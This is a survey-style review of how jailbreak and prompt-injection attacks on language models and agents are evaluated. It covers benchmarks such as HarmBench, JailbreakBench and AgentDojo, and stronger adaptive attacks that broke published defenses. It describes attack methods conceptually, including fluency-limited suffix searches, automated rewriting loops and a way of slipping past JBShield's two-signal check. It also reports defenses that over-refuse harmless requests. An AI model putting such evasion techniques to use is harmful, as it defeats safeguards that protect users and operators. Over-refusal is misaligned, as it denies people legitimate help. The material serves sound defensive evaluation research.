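Boreiko and colleagues tried to give text an equivalent of ε. Many jailbreak suffixes look like gibberish, so they limited how improbable the text could be. Their measure is a bigram model, which counts how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of books, web pages, code and other text:

P(next | current) = (number of times the pair occurs) / (number of times the current token occurs)

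They added one to each pair's count so that unseen pairs would not have a probability of zero. They then slid a window of eight tokens along the attacker's text. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

The attacker may use any text in which every window has a perplexity below 38,276. The team chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass. Suppose a common pair has a probability of one in 1,000 and a rare pair one in 10 million. A window of seven common pairs then has a perplexity of 1,000. Replacing two of them with rare pairs raises it to about 13,900, which is allowed, but replacing three raises it to about 51,800, which is over the limit.

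The threat model also fixes the setting. The attacker sends one message and can't change the developer's instructions or write the start of the model's answer. In addition, the team counted the computation needed to produce each attack, including any extra models it used. They estimated two operations per token for each of a model's parameters, and twice as much for a backward pass. These are the average success rates on the ten models for GCG, PRS and PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose:

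| Attack | No limit | Original attack, with the limit | Adapted attack, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The original versions of GCG and PRS failed almost completely under the limit. Both attacks regained most of their effectiveness once the team allowed only replacements that kept the text within it. PRS remained far more successful than PAIR, even though PAIR's prose was fluent from the start. A common limit therefore made the comparison fairer, but only after each attack had been adapted to it.

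Counting computation also showed that one defense was less useful than it had seemed. A developer can measure fluency with the protected language model itself, and earlier researchers had reported that attacks mostly failed against this filter. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests with either measure of fluency, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation when fluency was measured with the language model. A test that allows only a small, fixed amount of computation could therefore make the model seem safer with this filter, even though the filter only slowed the attack.

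Unlike ε, the limit can't settle which answers are correct, because it measures a text's fluency, not its meaning. A persuasive story written by a person can easily pass. The limit also depends on the language. After translation, it rejected 68.7% of the test requests in Finnish and 29.0% in German, but none in Korean or Chinese. Counting computation also leaves out human work. A ready-made jailbreak copied from a website would count as no computation, and PRS starts from a template that someone had to write. Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers will probably block such templates in newer models, so they soon lose their value.

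### Computer security or a better optimizer?

Nasr and colleagues think the comparison with images misled researchers. In computer security, people find the best attacks with help from software. Automatic search works well mainly where the problem is simple to state, such as guessing passwords. Attacking image classifiers turned out to be another such problem, and programs like PGD, which need little compute, broke defenses far more effectively than people could. Researchers then built similar programs for language models, but these are slow, need a lot of tuning and often do worse than experts working by trial and error. On this view, a thorough evaluation will usually need someone to study the defense and write an attack for it.

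They also object to tight limits on computation. They want to know whether a defense can be broken, so they give the attacker a large budget, and they don't regard a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. AutoAttack has a small fixed budget, which is acceptable for image classifiers made robust by adversarial training because much longer searches rarely change their scores. Nobody has shown that the same is true of language models.

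*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) is more optimistic. It credits AutoAttack with largely solving the evaluation problem for image classifiers and treats the lack of an equivalent for language models as a design problem. It sets out six requirements for a standard attack, then proposes training a language model to write jailbreaks. The attacker learns from a judge's scores and has access only to the target's answers, so it needs no gradients and can attack a model and its filters together.

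The evidence supports parts of both views. PRS shows that a simple automatic search can succeed where GCG fails, so the poor results of gradient attacks don't prove that automation can't work. Nasr and colleagues themselves used automatic attacks to break most of the twelve defenses they studied. But people wrote the template for PRS, and Nasr's team designed a separate scoring function for each defense they attacked with a trained model. A stronger optimizer could reduce this work and overcome the lack of gradients. Researchers would still have to decide what attackers may do and which answers count as harmful, and the better the optimizer became at raising a judge's score, the more the result would depend on that judge.

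## What do HarmBench, JailbreakBench and similar suites standardize?

Early papers on automated jailbreaks used their own requests, judges and settings. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues counted at least nine different setups, and papers rarely compared the same attacks. Two benchmarks from 2024 were designed to standardize most of these choices. HarmBench provides a set of attacks to run on any model. JailbreakBench provides ready-made defenses and a leaderboard, and relies on outside submissions for attacks.

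### HarmBench's behaviors and judge

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 510 behaviors in *HarmBench* after summarizing the usage policies of four AI companies. There are 200 self-contained requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that refer to an accompanying passage and 110 that refer to an image. The team tried to leave out requests that many people make for innocent reasons, such as writing encryption functions. They also wanted some requests that a search engine could not answer. One of them searched Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of several collections, and found answers to half of those from AdvBench, an older collection, but to none of the HarmBench requests with an accompanying passage.

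Researchers may tune their attacks and defenses on the 100 validation behaviors but not on the 410 test behaviors. There are also two judges, trained from different base models. Researchers may use the validation judge or one of their own to guide an attack's search, but not the judge that decides the final score. Some earlier attacks had used the same judge for both, so an attack could score higher by exploiting that judge's mistakes.

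The judge counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if, say, its code has errors. This is meant to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability. For copyright, however, the protected text must appear in the response.

Before trusting a judge, Mazeika and colleagues gave it three kinds of unusual response. The table shows how often four judges were right:

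| Judge | Model refuses, then complies | Harmless text | Harmful answer to a different request |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with an earlier paper's instructions | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench's judge | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

HarmBench's judge did well on these simple cases, though later studies found it much less accurate on harder ones.

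For a behavior y, an attack produces N test cases, x₁ to x_N, and

ASR(y) = (1/N) × (number of test cases xᵢ for which the judge accepts the response)

HarmBench's formula averages over attempts, whereas the version given earlier counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If an attack generates five prompts for a request and one works, HarmBench's formula gives 20% and the earlier version gives 100%.

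The length of the response can also change the ASR. Mazeika and colleagues found shifts of up to 30% from changing only the number of tokens the model generates, when the judge looked for refusal phrases. For instance, a short limit can cut off a response before the refusal appears. Earlier papers had not agreed on a length, but HarmBench sets it at 512 tokens and has the model always choose the most likely token.

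### Eighteen attacks and one new defense

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods on 33 models in HarmBench. Seven search for a suffix, as GCG does. Others use a second language model to write or rewrite the request. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks written by people and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. Two simple baselines are also included, one that puts each request into stored templates and one that sends it unchanged. HarmBench is therefore mainly a fixed-algorithm suite, with a few stored prompts.

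No attack worked well on every model. AutoDAN succeeded 75.0% of the time on Zephyr 7B, a model with no training to refuse harmful requests, but only 0.5% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time on the same Llama model.

Every open model was also vulnerable to at least one attack. The closed models are harder to assess because only eight of the 16 text attacks ran on them. No attack succeeded more than 5% of the time on Claude 2, but its interface had filters that the team could not remove, so this result does not show how robust the model itself was. Within model families, size had no consistent effect on robustness between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed much more between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

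HarmBench compares defenses built into a model and leaves out separate filters. Mazeika and colleagues argue that testing a filter requires attacks tailored to it, while a ready-made set of attacks can more easily test a model's own robustness. Their defense, R2D2, is a good test of that argument.

R2D2 is a form of adversarial training. Generating new attacks at every step would be too slow, because GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and continues to improve them as the model changes. Each training step works as follows:

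1. R2D2 picks eight prompts from the pool and improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. It updates the model to make the agreeable opening that GCG wants less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, so that it stays useful.

Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The loss for the model is

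L = −log(1 − p(agreeable opening | prompt)) − log p(refusal | prompt) + L_chat

where L_chat is the usual training loss on the conversations. The full run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model, shows what happens without R2D2:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
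| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 almost completely stopped GCG, the attack used in its training. It was far less effective against PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly revises the request. A benchmark containing only GCG and similar attacks would have made R2D2 look like a nearly complete solution. HarmBench revealed the weakness because it includes varied attacks, as AutoAttack does.

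### Averages and worst cases

HarmBench reports an ASR for each attack and ranks models by their average over all the attacks. AutoAttack instead counts an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. These two ways of combining results can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose three attacks run on two models with ten behaviors, numbered 1 to 10:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
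| Broken by attack 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Broken by attack 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Broken by attack 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Average ASR | 40% | 30% |
| ASR of the strongest attack | 40% | 30% |
| Worst case over attacks | 40% | 90% |

Someone who can try all three attacks will get nine of the ten behaviors from model B and only four from model A, even though model B looks safer on average and against the strongest single attack.

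HarmBench's results contain a milder case. Across the 16 text attacks, the average ASR is 18.9% for the R2D2 model and 34.0% for Alibaba's Qwen 7B Chat. But the strongest attack on each succeeds 60.8% of the time on the R2D2 model and 59.2% on Qwen. The R2D2 model's lower average comes almost entirely from the seven suffix searches, which average 2.7% on it and 33.8% on Qwen. The other nine attacks average 31.4% and 34.2%, respectively.

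The average therefore depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. If HarmBench had fewer suffix searches, the two models would look about equally robust. Adding an attack that never works would lower every model's average but leave the worst case unchanged.

The published rates only narrow the R2D2 model's worst-case attack success rate to between 60.8% and 100%. Calculating it exactly requires the judge's verdict for every behavior under every attack.

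### JailbreakBench

RobustBench directly influenced the second benchmark, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). The JailbreakBench leaderboard runs on RobustBench's code, and five of the paper's twelve authors had worked on RobustBench, including Francesco Croce, one of AutoAttack's two inventors. Another author, Florian Tramèr, had led the 2020 study that broke thirteen image defenses by hand.

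JailbreakBench has 100 behaviors in ten categories taken from OpenAI's usage policies. Its team wrote 55 of them and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and the contest that preceded HarmBench. Each behavior has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The maintainers flag any defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. This limit is lenient, since Llama 2 refused over 60% of them without any added defense.

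People who submit an attack must say whether it is white-box, black-box or transferred from another model. The attacker may send text of any length, but may not change the developer's instructions or write the start of the model's answer. The threat model restricts the attacker's access but has no equivalent of ε to limit the text.

JailbreakBench uses Llama 3 70B as its judge, which Chao and colleagues chose after comparing six judges with human labels. As in HarmBench, attacks may not use the official judge during their search. Models generate the most likely token at each step, but by default their responses are limited to 150 tokens, compared with 512 in HarmBench. The benchmarks also use different requests and judges, so their attack success rates are not comparable.

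The most distinctive part of JailbreakBench is its public collection of jailbreak prompts. Each entry includes the model's response, the judge's verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries. Many researchers had kept their prompts private, which made their results hard to check. The collection began with four attacks:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
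| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Popular template from a jailbreak website | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRS | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

PRS, a random search that starts from a handwritten template, was the only one of the four attacks that worked well on Llama 2. The leaderboard lists each attack separately, so a reader can find the highest success rate but not the share of behaviors that at least one attack broke.

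The results also show how quickly stored prompts go out of date. The popular template elicited 90% of the behaviors from Vicuna but none from the two GPT models, probably because OpenAI had blocked it. After Chao and colleagues released their prompts, GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, and they suspected that OpenAI had patched the models again.

### Replayed prompts in the defense results

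JailbreakBench includes code for five defenses that can be added to a model without changing it. SmoothLLM queries the model with ten randomly altered copies of the prompt. A perplexity filter blocks text that looks too improbable. Erase-and-Check removes parts of the prompt and checks what is left for harmful requests. Of the two simplest defenses, one replaces some words with synonyms and the other deletes words that are not in an English dictionary.

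Chao and colleagues first ran each attack on the undefended model, then replayed the prompts it had found with each defense switched on. These are the results for Vicuna:

| Defense | GCG prompts | PRS prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 68% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 88% |
| Erase-and-Check | 17% | 24% |
| Synonym replacement | 11% | 2% |
| Non-dictionary words removed | 18% | 91% |

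None of these figures comes from an attack run on the defended model. Replacing words with synonyms appears to stop PRS almost completely, although each word has only a 5% chance of being replaced. This may only mean that the prompts depend on their exact wording, and that a new search with the defense on would find others that work. PRS recovered similarly after Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to their fluency limit.

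Chao and colleagues describe replaying prompts as possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and say it gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. A proper test, in their view, needs an attack tailored to the defense, so they standardize the code for defenses but not for attacks. They hoped that easy access to the defenses would encourage people to write tailored attacks.

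RobustBench supplements AutoAttack with outside attacks. JailbreakBench prescribes no standard attack and so depends on outside ones, which means a new defense may look strong only because nobody has tried hard to break it.

### AdversariaLLM

Two researchers using the same attack may be running different code. AutoAttack has one widely used implementation, but attacks on language models exist in many versions, some faulty. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, presents a toolbox with corrected versions of twelve attacks.

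One of the faults is that older toolboxes missed some changes in how an attack is split into tokens. GCG searches through sequences of tokens, but someone attacking a hosted model can usually send only text, which the system then splits into tokens. If the end of the request and the start of the suffix form a common piece of text, the system may merge them into one token. The model then receives a different sequence from the one GCG found, and the attack may fail. Checking the suffix alone, as older toolboxes did, doesn't catch these merges, so the new toolbox checks the whole conversation.

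The stricter check rejected only an additional 2% of candidate prompts across 3,000 runs of GCG, but 94% of the runs contained at least one of these prompts. Together with other corrections, such as to misplaced spaces and end-of-turn tokens, the check raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% with the same model, requests and algorithm. Programming errors therefore probably made models look safer than they were in some published results. Other results may have counted attacks that no user could carry out by typing.

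The toolbox also makes a model's answers depend less on whether it generates them in a batch or one at a time. With the usual code, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token answer both ways 19% of the time. The toolbox's code raised this to 71%.

The toolbox doesn't set a budget for attacks, but it records the queries, time and computation they use. It counts the resources used to find a prompt separately from those used to sample answers to it. GCG uses nearly all of its resources to find the prompt, while Best-of-N, which makes small random changes and tries again, uses nearly all of its resources on sampling. A companion package contains 13 judges from earlier papers and warns users who depart from the original settings. The toolbox's main gap is that it is designed for defenses built into the model and does not directly support additions such as SmoothLLM.

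### Security Cube

Success rates alone give a narrow picture of an attack. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 judged attacks only by success rate. Their framework, Security Cube, adds measures such as cost, consistency and how well an attack transfers between models. They used it to test 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and five defenses on two of those models.

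One of their measures shows whether an attack works broadly or only on a few models. If αᵢ is the attack's success rate on model i, the concentration index is

C = Σᵢ ( αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ )²

With ten models, C is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. An attack called LLM-Adaptive has an average ASR of about 58% and a C of 0.16. It succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. An attack that worked equally well on six models and failed on the rest would have a C of one-sixth, or about 0.17.

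The measure of consistency is less convincing. It uses the standard deviation of success rates, where lower is better. An attack that always fails also has a standard deviation of zero, so the measure means little without the attack success rate (ASR).

Security Cube reports the ASR for each attack and an average for each model. For the three models with the lowest averages, the strongest attack gives a different order:

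| Model | Average ASR | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 23.6% | 64.0% |

On average, o1-mini is the most robust of the three, but Gemini 2.0 Flash best resists the strongest attack. Xu and colleagues describe o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a leap in robustness, partly because the attacks that worked best on older models nearly always fail on them. But ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside an apparently harmless task, succeeds on most requests to both models.

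Defenses can have the same kind of gap. The best of the five, Hidden State Guard, looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. On Mistral 7B, it blocked all the successful attempts from most attack methods, but only 32% of those from ActorBreaker, which spreads its request over several turns. ActorBreaker succeeded on 76% of requests without the defense, so it would still succeed on about half of all requests with it.

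### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium, designed its jailbreak test mainly for companies deciding whether a system is ready to release. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft, version 0.5, that starts with 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of harm. An automatic generator rewrites each prompt in several ways, for example by adding a fictional scenario, encoding the text or translating it. The generator does not adjust to the system under test, so the benchmark works much like a stored-prompt suite. This version leaves out attacks that search for a prompt, such as GCG.

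The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without attacks − share of safe responses under attack

A system that gives safe responses 95% of the time normally and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 points. A system that drops from 60% to 58% has a gap of 2 points, although it is much less safe in both conditions. Goel and colleagues therefore report both safe-response rates along with the gap. The rate under attack pools responses to many kinds of attack, so it can stay high even if one attack is very effective.

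In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which gives the results for text, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack than without it, with 29 dropping one grade and six dropping two. No system did better than "Good", the middle of five grades. The results show that even simple, well-known attacks have an effect. They cannot help anyone choose between products, because MLCommons did not name the systems.

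### Fixed parts and current use

The five projects fix different parts of an evaluation:

| Suite | Requests | Attacks | Judge | Attack budget | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 fixed behaviors | 18 fixed methods, a few with stored prompts | Fixed | Set separately for each method | ASR per attack, averaged to rank models |
| JailbreakBench | 100 fixed behaviors | Any that people submit, with prompts stored | Fixed | No limit, but records queries and tokens | ASR per attack |
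| AdversariaLLM | Choice of existing collections | 12 algorithms | Choice of 13 | Recorded, not fixed | ASR at each step of an attack |
| Security Cube | HarmBench's behaviors | 13 methods | Compares several | Recorded, not fixed | ASR per attack and average |
| MLCommons | 1,200 fixed prompts | Fixed types of rewriting | Fixed | Set by the number of rewritten prompts | Grades and the Resilience Gap |

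HarmBench is the closest to AutoAttack because it reruns a fixed set of algorithms on each model. But none of the five uses AutoAttack's main metric, the share of inputs on which every attack fails. None sets a common budget for different search algorithms either, so a method may score higher only because it makes more attempts.

HarmBench's requests are still in use in 2026, for example in Security Cube, although the models from the original comparison are now several generations old. Developers may have trained newer models on these public requests, but Xu and colleagues ran two additional experiments and concluded that this did not explain the newer models' better results. JailbreakBench planned in 2024 to rely largely on outside contributors for updates, and its behaviors are also available in AdversariaLLM. MLCommons had planned a full version of its benchmark for early 2026 but still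 listed it as a draft in June.

The more recent *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by the cost of attacking them. The research organization FAR.AI tested the models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A ranking by cost can still separate models when all of them can eventually be jailbroken.

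## Do fixed suites encourage weak evaluation of language model defenses?

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and similar suites make results easier to compare, but they may also make it easier to publish a defense that has never faced a serious attack. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, makes this charge and describes two kinds of weak test that had become common. Some researchers replay jailbreaks or prompt injections that worked on earlier models. Others run a general attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defense. The second criticism also applies to suites with fixed attack algorithms, so even a defense that withstood all 18 of HarmBench's attacks would count as poorly tested. Nasr and colleagues consider these evaluations worse than those of image defenses a decade earlier.

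### Stronger attacks on twelve defenses

They supported the charge by attacking twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the target's responses, keeps the best texts and uses them to write new ones. For each defense, the team chose the version of this loop that seemed most likely to work. Two automated versions produced most of the results:

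- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another language model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search gives up after 800 queries to the target.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker is a language model with no safety training. It sees the target's response and a score, and gets five tries per session. Training over many sessions teaches it to score higher. The team also gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

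Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich. It simulates an AI agent that handles email, travel, chat messages and bank payments for a user. Some of the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, and a program checks whether the agent carried them out.

| Defense | How it works | Tasks from | Automated attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
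| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside data | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt found by optimization | HarmBench | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful processing | HarmBench | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | AlpacaFarm | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | AgentDojo | 96% |
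| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | AgentDojo | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | AgentDojo | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data stops a model from repeating a secret | OpenPromptInjection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | AgentDojo | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

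These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team used different tasks, models and attacks for different rows. The twelve defenses are not a random sample either, since Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside data. They did so because injected text could not change the plan in most of their scenarios. Human contestants separately attacked the AgentDojo defenses and succeeded in every scenario.

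MetaSecAlign's inventors had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo. When Nasr's team ran AgentDojo's stored attack on the same model, it succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 96% for the search. Such a large difference suggests that the stored attack measured almost nothing about the defense. But the team also ran both attacks on models with no defense at all, and those results give a more complicated picture:

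| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
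| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the stored attack never worked, even without a defense, so any defense, including one that did nothing, would have scored a perfect 0%. The search still found differences between the defenses.

The stored attack was more informative on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded 30% of the time without a defense and 28% with Spotlighting, so it already showed that Spotlighting barely helped. The 1% success rate that makes Spotlighting look strong comes from a different model, MetaSecAlign, on which the stored attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. The stored attack also ranked the defenses on Gemini in roughly the right order, and both attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard and MELON. This does not fit well with Nasr and colleagues' remark that defenses reporting near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest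 to break.

PIGuard's apparent strength had a high price, since Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

The search succeeds more often than AgentDojo's stored attack partly because it is a better attack and partly because it gets more attempts. The stored attack gets one try per scenario, while the search succeeds if any of up to 800 queries works. Successful searches rarely needed that many, with a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense.

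### Evidence from other teams

A US government test separates these changes better. In January 2025, NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described experiments on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. Staff at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on randomly selected office tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, though they had not been designed for them.

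The new attacks were also fixed by the time of the final measurement. They did better because people had written them for this model, while the old ones predated its release. Stored attacks therefore become weak as developers and defenses adapt to them, not simply because they are stored.

The gap has the same direction in later studies, but its size varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of Nasr's twelve defenses on AgentDojo. They took the highest attack success rate against each defense and averaged these rates. On a small Qwen model, the average was 21.7% with stored attacks and 41.8% with six attacks that adjusted to the target's behavior. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

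Even these smaller gaps may be overstated. He and colleagues ran the stored attacks on 420 cases but could run the adapting attacks on only 40, which they chose from cases where the model was vulnerable, so the same attack would probably score higher on those 40 than on all 420. They also had their own defense to promote, which they say kept every adapting attack below 10%.

Other researchers had broken some of the same kinds of defenses earlier. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues got past eight prompt injection defenses in 2025, with success rates above 50%. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, reports that these worked some of the time against most defenses that had stopped the stored attack.

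A low success rate for stored attacks can still mean that a defense is strong. The defense Progent uses ordinary code outside the model to check an agent's actions against a set of rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they then wrote specifically for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

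This is encouraging, but an attacker who knows the defense should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The lower figure may be due to chance or to a badly built tailored attack. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten template and one fairly weak model, and say their result does not establish that such defenses are harder to break.

### JBShield's adaptive test

JBShield shows that evaluators can go wrong even without using a stored suite. It checks for two signals inside a language model, one associated with harmful requests and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its inventors tested it with a version of GCG modified to attack these signals, which is an adaptive evaluation by the usual standards, and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B.

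Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat that attack exactly, because its inventors had not described its loss in detail or published its code. Ordinary GCG failed in their own tests as well. They then tried three modified versions on 100 HarmBench requests:

| What the attack targets | Requests for which it produced a suffix | Success among those suffixes | Successes out of 100 requests |
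|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| JBShield's signal for harmful requests | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The first version made the model less likely to refuse, but JBShield caught almost all its prompts. The other two exploited the rule that both signals must be strong by weakening the signal for harmful requests and leaving the jailbreak signal alone. JBShield let their prompts through.

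Derya and Sunar report success as a share of the suffixes that each attack produced, which makes the combined version look slightly better, but the two versions succeeded on the same number of the 100 requests. JBShield also has a second stage that alters the model's internal activity instead of only flagging the prompt. The combined attack succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests with that stage active.

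The original test failed because its attack was too weak, even though the inventors had designed that attack specifically against their own defense. Derya and Sunar propose a replacement defense and report that their best tailored attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time. That figure deserves the same caution as JBShield's 0%, because in both cases the defense's inventors wrote the attack.

### Did the suites cause the weak tests?

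Image defenses had the same problem before a standard suite existed. In 2018, two years before AutoAttack appeared, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine new defenses depended on gradient masking. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses, many of which had gone through adaptive evaluations by their inventors, as JBShield had. Overstated results also occur in research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants in a model during training. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025) examined 183 papers and concluded that common practice may substantially overestimate how well backdoor defenses work.

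For language models, a more likely original cause of weak evaluation than fixed suites is that researchers had no strong attack they could run with modest compute. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) discussed this problem several months before HarmBench and JailbreakBench appeared, and estimated that GCG took 100,000 to a million times as much compute as attacks on images.

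They also tried to do what critics of fixed suites recommend. One of the defenses they tested was a perplexity filter, which caught essentially all of GCG's suffixes. Jain and colleagues then changed GCG's loss to

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

where L_target rewards an agreeable answer, L_perplexity rewards fluent text, and α sets the balance between them. With images, they would have expected an attack to satisfy both goals easily. With text, success collapsed as α increased. At α = 0.1, the highest value at which the attack still worked, only 20% of the prompts got past a version of the filter that checked ten tokens at a time.

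Jain and colleagues could not tell whether the filter was strong or the search was bad at writing fluent text. The second explanation now looks at least partly right, because in later experiments by Boreiko and colleagues, an adapted version of the random search PRS usually succeeded even with a limit on perplexity. Jain's team had tested the filter with an adaptive attack, and the test still made it look stronger than it was.

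Nasr and colleagues themselves say that researchers fall back on stored prompts and runs that use little compute because effective automated attacks are scarce and take a lot of compute. On this account, the suites filled an existing gap.

A suite can still make the problem worse. AgentDojo comes only with stored attacks, and JailbreakBench makes it easy to replay old prompts against a new defense. A researcher can therefore report a near-zero score on a respected benchmark without writing an attack, and reviewers may accept it as a standard result. Designers may also build a defense around the kinds of attack in the suite. He and colleagues blame some failures on training with a few handwritten templates, which teaches a model to recognize a style of injection instead of checking whether an action serves the user's request.

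None of these studies measures how much the suites contributed to weak evaluation. That would require comparing how many defenses survived a stronger attack in papers that used a suite and in similar papers that didn't. It has also become harder to justify a weak evaluation by the lack of a strong attack. By late 2025, Nasr's search could often break an AgentDojo defense in fewer than 100 queries, although each query meant running a whole agent.

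### Keeping the tasks and changing the attacks

Nasr and colleagues still used benchmarks, taking their jailbreak requests from HarmBench and most of their injection tasks from AgentDojo. The government team kept AgentDojo's tasks and replaced its attacks, and Derya and Sunar tried all three of their attacks on HarmBench requests. In each case, fixed tasks made the results easier to interpret. If the government team had changed the tasks along with the attack, nobody could have told whether the rise from 11% to 81% came from a better attack or from easier tasks.

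The objection to fixed suites is therefore much stronger for attacks than for behaviors. A stored attack stops being useful once defenses have adapted to it, but a harmful request or an injected task can remain a reasonable goal for years.

Fixed tasks need maintenance too. The government team spent several days improving AgentDojo. It fixed errors in the scenarios, added more serious goals, such as running a malicious program or sending personalized phishing emails, and released the code as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a shared platform for testing prompt injection, reports that defenses effective on one benchmark often fail on others. The platform has common code for running benchmarks, attacks and defenses, so a researcher can add a new attack without rebuilding the rest of the test.

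*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of test. Fixed attacks that a defense's designers have not seen can show whether it works beyond the examples they used. A new attack on the finished defense can show whether it has only moved the weakness elsewhere, and a defense could pass either test and fail the other.

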